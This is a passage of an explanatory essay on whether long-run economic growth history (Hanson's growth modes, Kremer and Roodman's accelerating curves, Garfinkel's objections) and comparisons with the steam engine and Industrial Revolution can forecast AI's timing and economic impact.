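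World population is a clearer test of hyperbolic curves, because the forecast gave an exact date, which has passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a formula much like the one for the milestones described population growth from AD 1 to 1958 very accurately. The formula made the population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A little over eight billion people were alive that day, and growth had stopped following the curve half a century earlier. Korotayev gives this as a reason not to take the end dates of 2027 and 2029 literally.

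### Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has separately predicted since 1999 that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he recalls that when he first gave the date, Stanford University held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, and they thought it would take about a hundred years. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to Cha's *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”* (2026).

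The coincidence with Korotayev's 2029 means little, since Kurzweil did not get his date from the milestones. His reasoning in 2005 and 2006 ran as follows:

1. Reproducing the workings of the human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the higher figure to be cautious.
2. Supercomputers would have the necessary power by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020.
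3. Brain scanning was improving so fast that researchers would have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
4. Computers would therefore pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

The third step did not happen as Kurzweil described, since developers trained today's language models mainly on text instead of copying them from brain scans. He had allowed for this, writing in 2006 that the brain was not the only source of intelligent methods, and that his analysis of it was more like a proof that such methods could be found in time. His more basic prediction was that once computing became cheap enough, somebody would find software to use it. That prediction has held up well. Much of the progress since then has come from training models with far more computing power, and anyone who trusted the hardware trend in 1999 would have been much better prepared for 2026 than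 the experts at Stanford, if Kurzweil remembers their view correctly.

The forecast will be hard to judge in 2029 because its wording has changed. In 2005 the test was whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much stronger version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The same work reports that in 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower. Loose wording may be one reason for the gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010, which was wrong if taken literally but could also be read loosely to mean little more than that digital devices would become smaller and more popular.

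The weaker version of the 2029 forecast now looks quite likely to come true, but the stronger one is still in dispute. Its date is later than the AI Futures Project's latest dates for superhuman AI researchers and about twenty years earlier than the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The stronger version also covers physical work, which the survey mostly leaves out.

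## Hunting, farming and industry as steps in economic growth

Economic growth can be used to look for acceleration in history without a list of great events. World product, the value of everything people produce in a year, has grown faster as it has become larger. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some researchers see a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, while others see a single curve in which growth has sped up continuously. Both groups have extrapolated these patterns and projected an enormous economic change within about a century. People who think AGI is near often cite these projections.

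### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the first description in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), which modelled world product over two million years. He took most of his 54 data points from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived them from population estimates. Until recent centuries most people consumed about as much as their ancestors had, so population is a fair guide to production.

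Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the series with an average error of 1.7%. Within each mode, output always takes the same time to double.

| Mode | Time to double | When it became dominant | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
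| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold by 2000 |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The figure of 6.3 years looks wrong, since the economy was taking about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote. His explanation is that the world was still in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry. He combined an old mode, x, with a new one, y, like this:

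world product = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

A large value of a makes the change from one mode to the next sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it gradual. If a is 1, the two modes add up. The best fit was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because industry helped farmers and better farming freed workers for industry.

Hanson suggests that faster growth did not start earlier because a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. The mode can then exist on a small scale long before it affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when the whole economy took around a century to double. Hanson noted that computer hardware was growing fast enough in his own time to suggest a new mode, but he warned that fast-growing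 activities almost always slow down once they run into the limits of the wider economy, so a booming industry is only weak evidence of one.

### How much the forecast varies

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. The economy's doubling time had halved 7.9 times in the change to farming and 7.2 times in the change to industry. Halving the current 6.3 years another 7.2 times gives a little over two weeks. If such a mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than it had in the previous two million years.

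Hanson gave different answers in other versions of the same work. The table's first row comes from a short announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), and the next two come from the May 2000 paper. The fourth comes from the final abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998), and the last from a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias).

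| Version | Next time to double | When it might begin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, four modes added together | 18 days to four years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| May 2000, three modes, Hanson's preferred fit | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| December 2000 | days | within a century |
| Later blog post | a month or less | within a century or so |

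The second row has a wide range because that version needs an extra mode, beginning around 1730, to fit the slow change to industry. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret. It splits the Industrial Revolution into two modest steps, and if the next step is also modest, the economy will double every year or every four years. Whether the predicted doubling time is two weeks or four years therefore depends largely on whether the Industrial Revolution was one step or two. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three eras more loosely and expects a fourth to bring double-digit annual growth, with the economy doubling in years.

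The dates are even less reliable. When Hanson tested his preferred model using only the data up to 1900, it produced almost the right pace for industry, doubling every 6.4 years, but had industry becoming dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. His formula also implies that the economy should have been doubling about every 13 years between 2000 and 2020, but it took 19, which suggests that the growth rate was wrong too.

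The forecast rests on only two transitions between economic modes, and the similarity of their ratios could easily be a coincidence. Hanson adds a third transition by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, but he admits that this is not obviously growth in world product. His figures for the hunting era before 10,000 BC are two population estimates. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited progress over tens of millennia, which is compatible with a doubling every 224,000 years but also with long periods of no growth.

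### A single accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains how growth could accelerate without separate modes. It assumes that each person has about the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. An invention takes no more work to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do, so a larger population improves everyone's technology faster. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer also assumes that better technology leads to more people, not richer ones, until population reaches the new limit of the food supply. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

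Kremer's figures roughly fit this. From 10,000 BC to 1960, world population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This comparison is useful evidence because it does not depend on the shape of a single world curve.

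A more general version of the idea is:

g = s · y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If B is 0, y^B is always 1, so growth stays at the rate s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's simple model. With any B above 0, growth is *superexponential*, meaning the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

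Superexponential growth reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from output y₀ and growth rate g₀, output after t years is:

y = y₀ · (1 − B·g₀·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero after 1/(B·g₀) years. Because it is raised to a negative power, output becomes infinite at that point. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy estimated B at 0.55 from world product since 10,000 BC. With growth of 3% a year, the formula gives infinite output after 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

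| Output, relative to the start | Annual growth rate | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 19 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 32 |
| 8 | 9.4% | 41 |
| 16 | 13.8% | 47 |
| 32 | 20% | 52 |
| 1,024 | 136% | 59 |

Each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 61 years. They would fit into 33 years if B were 1, but would take more than three centuries if B were 0.1.

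Roodman added random shocks to this simple formula, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. In twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. Most of the real figures lie near the middle of the model's predictions, between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations starting from 2019, output became infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

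Roodman's date of 2047 is forty years earlier than the simple calculation gives if it starts from 2026, mainly because he fitted his curve to the whole of history and the economy has fallen behind that curve. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with a B of 0.55, it would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

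Roodman does not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. He notes that his model leaves out three things. Innovations take time to spread, but the model treats progress as infinitely many tiny steps that reach everyone at once. People would also change how much they invest as the economy changed. Finally, the economy depends on energy and natural resources. When he added resources that production uses up to the model, output rose steeply and then collapsed to nothing.

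He takes the infinity as a sign of direction. Output may become vastly larger, most plausibly through AI, or the human economy may collapse. Either way, the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Von Foerster's population formula supports this caution, since it stopped working within a few years of its publication, when people began to have fewer children.

In a less technical account of his work for Open Philanthropy, Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. If people double all four, output quadruples, because twice as many workers have twice as much equipment and skill, and better technology doubles their productivity. The larger output pays for larger investments, and in the next round output rises ninefold. Economists usually avoid this accelerating growth by assuming that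 technology or population grows at a fixed rate that the economy does not affect. Because such models assume steady growth, they are not good evidence that it is the natural state of an economy, but this does not show that acceleration is about to resume.

### Why AI might restart the loop

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the term "transformative AI", used Roodman's work in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century ever. In *The Duplicator*, he describes Kremer's mechanism as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. In his example, two people start with two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the supply. There is now food for eight people, and each of them has an idea that raises the supply by half, which gives food for about 205. Each later idea raises the supply by a smaller proportion,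 but growth still speeds up because more people are having ideas.

The loop broke during the *demographic transition*, when families became richer and began to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population. In the United States, according to Roodman, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Karnofsky uses this to explain why growth has been roughly constant in modern times. Raising a child also takes many years and a lot of work, and money can speed it up only a little.

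Karnofsky then imagines a machine that makes instant copies of adults. Output could be spent directly on more researchers, and the economy might double every year or every month until it ran into physical limits. The machine stands in for AI or "digital people" (detailed simulations of human minds), which a computer could copy in the same way (Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*). An AI that can do research is software, so a company with more money can buy more chips and run more copies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three such loops, some of which would take five to twenty years to have an effect rather than a few months.

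This is a better argument than extending a curve because it explains why growth accelerated in the past, why the acceleration stopped, and what would restart it. If AI can replace researchers, growth may accelerate, but the argument doesn't show when AI will be able to do so, and someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can accept all of it.

### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that economic growth has accelerated steadily. He reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data, which he trusts somewhat more, fit the theory of steady acceleration slightly poorly. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thinks this could have been a one-off change, in which case there is no long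 trend to extend. He also believes that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth in early farming societies.

The data problem is serious enough that an error in one population estimate could make a slowdown in growth look like a speedup. Kremer puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures growth sped up, with the population doubling about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the theory, concedes in reply to Garfinkel that the figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. If the true population was 255 million, growth slowed down, with the population doubling about every 1,670 years before AD 1 and about every 2,030 years afterwards.

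Christiano still prefers smooth acceleration. He argues that a model with three separate growth modes should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters, yet it fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel replies that the data since 1500 are still poor, and he sees no reason for a change lasting several centuries to follow a neat curve. Christiano also says that the belief in distinct revolutions comes from the same sort of guesswork as the early population figures. But he accepts that smooth acceleration would be hard to defend if growth before farming was zero rather than slow.

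Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means a B of 1, when any B above 0 eventually leads to an explosion. This is correct, but the early data don't establish that B was above 0. When Garfinkel fitted the formula to population before 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes ordinary exponential growth. Roodman also complains that people who compare the two accounts by eye rarely state what would count as a bad fit. His own test partly contradicted his model. Open Philanthropy reports that when he used only data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. The Industrial Revolution therefore seems to have been more than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend, and Roodman says he is open to the idea that growth accelerates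 in episodes.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers whether it would matter if Garfinkel were right. If growth came in separate modes rather than along a smooth curve, the obvious alternative is Hanson's forecast, which also gives an explosion within about a century. Karnofsky thinks his conclusions would survive with somewhat weaker support. But he admits that there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern, and a one-off change would leave nothing to extrapolate. Garfinkel's account fits the evidence about as well as the others and gives no forecast.

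### The slowdown since about 1960

The modern figures are far more reliable than the ancient ones, and they are evidence against continued acceleration. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In Roodman's test, output has fallen further and further below the model's predictions since 1960. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, through the arrival of railways, electricity and computers.

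*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) goes further and argues that productivity grows by about the same absolute amount each year rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth rate falls as it rises. If productivity is 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. This corresponds to B = −1 in the formula above. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from many countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasts of productivity match it.

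Philippon's result does not rule out another acceleration. He estimates that the amount added to productivity each year increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This resembles Garfinkel's view that growth changes in rare steps, except that these three steps came within three centuries. Growth in total output also depends on population and capital, not only on productivity.

The slowdown weakens forecasts that simply extend the curve to 2047. It is less of a problem for Karnofsky, since under his loop, growth stops accelerating when births no longer rise with output. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth argues more modestly that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out a future increase in the growth rate. That seems right, but people could make the same argument at any time, so it doesn't help predict when the increase would come.

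### Whether self-improving AI would explode

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes a narrower prediction, that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model uses the same superexponential formula, with a B of about 0.78. Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have provided, and he cites population as an example of how rapid growth often levels off.

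He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers found more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The research effort needed to keep improving computer chips at the same pace grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more work than the last, and self-improvement may fade.

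This is a serious objection, but AI also increases the number of researchers looking for ideas, which may offset the growing difficulty of finding them. Economists measure this balance with r, the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of progress provides more than enough labour for the next, and slows if r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

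In the simplest model, where AI does all the research, B equals 1 − 1/r, so an r of 1.2 gives a B of 0.17 and an r of 1.9 gives 0.47. These estimates already include the fall in research productivity that Thorstad describes, since they measure how much progress past effort produced. They don't resolve his doubt about whether a growth rate can last, because r may fall as the easier discoveries run out. According to the same 2026 work, the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

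*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second requirement. AI must become cheaper to run, which increases the number of automated researchers, and also able to do more of the research. Cheaper AI plays the role of births in Kremer's model. The number of AI researchers would otherwise be fixed, and progress could not even stay exponential. But if AI gained no new abilities, people would become the limiting factor, however many AI researchers there were.

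### Economists on bottlenecks

Faster AI research would not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. Economists usually use *explosive growth* to mean roughly ten times the normal rate in the richest countries, or about 30% a year (Hear This Idea, 2024). The main obstacle in recent models is the *weak link*, a task that other work depends on and that AI cannot speed up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, so even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% will prevent a singularity.

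If people still spend 1% of their present working time on checking, and AI does everything else almost instantly, output can rise up to a hundredfold. Open Philanthropy estimates that world product rose from $741 billion in 1820 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, slightly less than a hundredfold. Tasks that still need people can therefore rule out infinite growth while allowing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The size of the change depends on how much of the economy consists of such tasks and how quickly AI learns to do them.

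Physical work may be a larger obstacle than checking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that in an economy where some essential tasks require a body, human labour can remain necessary even with unlimited computing power if automating one of those tasks is infinitely costly. This is a strong condition, since robots are improving and few physical tasks are likely to remain impossible to automate forever. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists obstacles within AI research, including shortages of human judgement, data, and chips for experiments and training.

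How fast AI takes over tasks may matter as much as how many it leaves to people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which slow-improving tasks hold growth back, and one from 2026 in which growth can still explode if automation advances quickly enough. The models' mathematics is mostly consistent, but their conclusions differ because their builders make different assumptions about how easily fast-improving tasks can substitute for slow-improving ones. There are few data on this for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

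At the cautious end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, because tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success are hard for AI to learn. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately limited his estimate to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research. His estimate therefore leaves out most of the loop that Karnofsky describes, and will be too low if AI agents keep taking over longer and less well-defined tasks.

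Jones describes a range of outcomes in a Stanford interview (McDowell (2026)). In the first, AI is the next general-purpose technology and keeps growth at about its usual rate until another one arrives. Electricity and computers did the same, changing how people lived without lifting American growth far above 1.7% for long, so a technology can be transformative without starting a new growth mode.

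### What growth history implies for size and timing

The historical evidence is most useful for judging how much growth can speed up. Output grew far faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, whether the acceleration was a jump, part of a smooth curve or a one-off change. Forecasters who dismiss much faster growth as unprecedented are considering only the last two centuries. The evidence doesn't show whether growth will speed up again, or by how much. Hanson's method alone gives doubling times for output ranging from a few days to four years.

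This argument is much weaker on timing. Roodman's 2047 is the date when a formula reaches infinity, and Hanson's dates run from 1963 to 2162, but neither is a forecast of AGI. The argument that AGI must come before such growth, because only AI could plausibly cause it, assumes that the growth will happen. Roodman's curve has also been too high for sixty years, which is a reason to give its date little weight.

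The growth models are more useful for recognising a growth explosion once it has begun. Christiano suggests that an automated part of the economy might double every year or two while the rest grew normally. By the time it made up a tenth of output, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. A change that large would be visible in ordinary economic statistics, but world growth is still about 3% a year.

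## The steam engine and the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work and farming to machines and factories, which began in Britain in the late 18th century. To convey how large AI's effects will be, people compare AI either with that whole change or with the steam engine, its most famous invention. The two comparisons imply effects of very different sizes, because economic historians estimate that steam added surprisingly little to the British economy.

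### The claims

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes the largest claim. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He repeated the claim in June 2026 at an event covered by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes a podcast in which he ties the claim to AGI and describes the change as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. The comparison doesn't support that date, because it concerns what happens after AGI arrives.

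Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, was more cautious. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, he called AI's consequences "possibly as transformational as some of the major technological inventions" of recent centuries, and named the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet (Fortune, 2024). He began the same sentence by acknowledging that the bank did not know AI's full effect or how fast it would come (Fox Business, *Dimon says AI could have similar impact as the printing press*).

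By late 2026 President Trump was also making the comparison. On 20 November, after Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, he called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, believe it or not", adding that this was what "they" say and that he agreed (NDTV Profit, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*, 2026). He had used nearly the same words in September to explain why he would never stifle AI's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

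Economists have made a more careful version of the claim. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), its main points are that AI *may* become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this *could* transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. Daron Acemoglu also signed. His low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is compatible with the statement, which is about what a much more powerful AI could do.

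### From Newcomen's pump to the railway

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston into the vacuum. Steam for the next stroke had to reheat the cylinder. The engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, so it was economical mainly where coal was very cheap, as at a coal mine. Its piston also moved back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning a mill's machinery. Some factory owners used an engine only to lift water back above a water wheel.

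In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second chamber where the steam could cool while the main cylinder stayed hot. This cut coal use to about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. Later versions of the engine could also turn a shaft. But Watt's engines ran at low pressure, which made them too bulky and heavy to drive a vehicle, and for many purposes a water wheel still cost less.

Steam at high pressure pushes harder, so a smaller engine can do the same work with less coal. Arthur Woolf pioneered such engines early in the 19th century for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Cotton mills couldn't use them until better boilers arrived in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when physicists explained why it saved fuel. Coal use fell to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds by the early 20th.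 High pressure also made engines light enough for locomotives, but they were still too heavy for ploughing, and most farmers didn't mechanise that work until they had petrol and diesel engines.

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, brings together the figures for Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). The costs in the table are in the prices of the time and are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except in 1760, when steam engines worked only in mines.

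| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine and 61 years after Watt's patent. Its cost to mill owners had not fallen in the previous thirty years. By 1870 steam supplied about nine-tenths of the power in the table, but mining and cotton used almost half of it, and farming and most services used hardly any.

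### What steam added to productivity

*Growth accounting* divides economic growth among its sources. For Britain, Crafts uses this equation:

growth in output = 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Between 1831 and 1873, British output grew by 2.4% a year. Capital grew by 2.25% a year, which accounts for 0.9 points of that growth, and labour grew by 1.25%, which accounts for 0.75. The remaining 0.75 points are *total factor productivity*, the growth that increases in capital and labour do not account for. Economists usually credit it to better technology and organisation, although it also includes any errors in the other figures.

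Crafts estimates steam's contribution to growth by treating engines as a separate kind of capital and adding two effects. The first is the growth in horsepower per worker multiplied by the share of national income that engines earned. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but engines earned only 1.2% of income, so this effect contributed 0.06 percentage points a year. The second effect, the fall in the cost of each horsepower, added another 0.06. He does the same for railways.

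| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Added up year by year, these contributions had raised British output per worker by only about 1% by 1830, after seventy years, and by about 23% by 1910. Steam accounts for roughly 4% of the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1831, the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution, and for about a quarter of the growth over the following forty years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, puts the peak in steam's annual contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

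Even in its best decades, steam added less each year than computers and telecommunications did in the United States, where they contributed 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990 and 1.79 between 1996 and 2001. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which somewhat raises the figures for computers, but Crafts estimates that removing this effect would not close the gap. He also notes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

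A literal comparison with steam therefore implies a pessimistic forecast for AI's early decades. Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1% to 1.5% over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Steam took about seventy years to have an effect that large, so even one of the lowest prominent forecasts for AI implies a start several times faster than steam's.

Growth accounting does not measure *spillovers*, the benefits a technology brings to people who do not pay for it. Crafts thinks steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities. After 1850 the spillovers may have been much larger, because better engines gave factories a smooth, continuous flow of power and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. If so, the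 peak would be higher than the table suggests but in the same period. Growth accounting also cannot show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, since investors might have put their money into something else almost as good.

### The United States without railways

The economic historian Robert Fogel addressed that kind of question in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He used a *counterfactual*, a calculation about a world in which one thing is missing. He took the farm goods that American railways carried in 1890 and estimated what it would have cost to move the same tonnage between the same places by river, canal and wagon. He included the cost of slower delivery, of cargo lost on the way, and of storing goods while the canals were frozen. The difference between this total and the actual cost of using the railways is the *social saving*. For farm goods it came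 to less than 3% of national product, or roughly one year's economic growth. Most people had assumed that the country could not have developed without railways.

Critics mainly object that Fogel changed only the means of transport and held the rest of the economy fixed. Railways also affected where people farmed, how large factories grew and how far they could sell, and canal owners might have charged more if all that traffic had depended on them. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included manufacturing and estimated a far larger loss. They argued that many factories were producing less than they profitably should have, so reaching new customers by rail brought gains beyond the savings on freight. Fogel's defenders can answer that holding tonnage fixed overstates the loss, because without trains people would have shipped less and avoided some of the extra cost.

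The dispute over the figure does not affect Fogel's more general point that a technology's value depends on the next best alternative. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this to AI and suggests that using it to write marketing copy and answer customers' questions is, like the railways, only somewhat better than the existing way of doing things. That seems fair for those uses, but the method suits routine work better than discovery. Nobody in 2025 could have ordered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a slower, more expensive source, so there is no alternative cost to compare.

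### The 3% ceiling

The Gradient's 2023 essay argues more broadly that although steam, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet each changed how people live, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. It concludes that people should not expect AI to push growth above that rate unless they have strong evidence that AI is different. It predicts that AI will be transformative "in the same way the internet was".

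Even under a 3% ceiling, income could double in about 23 years and rise nineteenfold in a century. But the ceiling rules out the growth explosions that Hanson and Roodman projected from the long-run record. The essay explains the ceiling partly by the idea, also found in economists' growth models, that the sectors technology fails to improve are weak links that hold back the rest.

The essay's doubts about the technology have held up less well than its account of history. It suggested that companies might run out of training data by 2026 and that a tenfold increase in computing power would be too expensive to be practical, but AI has kept improving quickly since then.

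The ceiling also applies only to the leading economy. China and other poorer countries have grown much faster than 3% for decades by adopting existing technologies, while the leading economy probably grows more slowly because it has to wait for new inventions. If so, the 3% figure partly measures how fast people can invent, and it would be a poor guide to an economy in which AI does much of the inventing. The essay accepts that growth could accelerate if AI automated innovation itself, as some growth models predict, but it considers this automation very hard to achieve because research also includes physical steps such as filling test tubes.

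### The internet as a better comparison

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist, replied to Dimon in 2024 that comparing AI with the steam engine had become a cliché. She expects AI's effects to be broader, since steam mainly changed physical work and transport, while AI also affects creativity, decisions and personal relationships. She prefers to compare AI with the internet, which spread quickly, became part of daily life, and brought problems people can still see with privacy, misinformation and the power of a few companies. Steam's harms are a distant memory, so she thinks the steam comparison gives "a rose-tinted view of the future".

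She writes that broad adoption of steam in factories and railways took another 150 years after Watt, which would be the 1920s, but Britain already had 7,000 miles of railway by the early 1850s. Her account of the harms is better supported. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages after the power loom arrived. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation while output per worker rose. Steam itself was probably not the main cause, because it added so little before 1830. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the period is not an example of a general-purpose technology doing great harm to workers' living standards.

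Olson also points out that nobody feared the steam engine would go rogue and destroy civilisation. That is a real difference, but nobody feared this of the internet either, so it counts equally against the analogy she chose.

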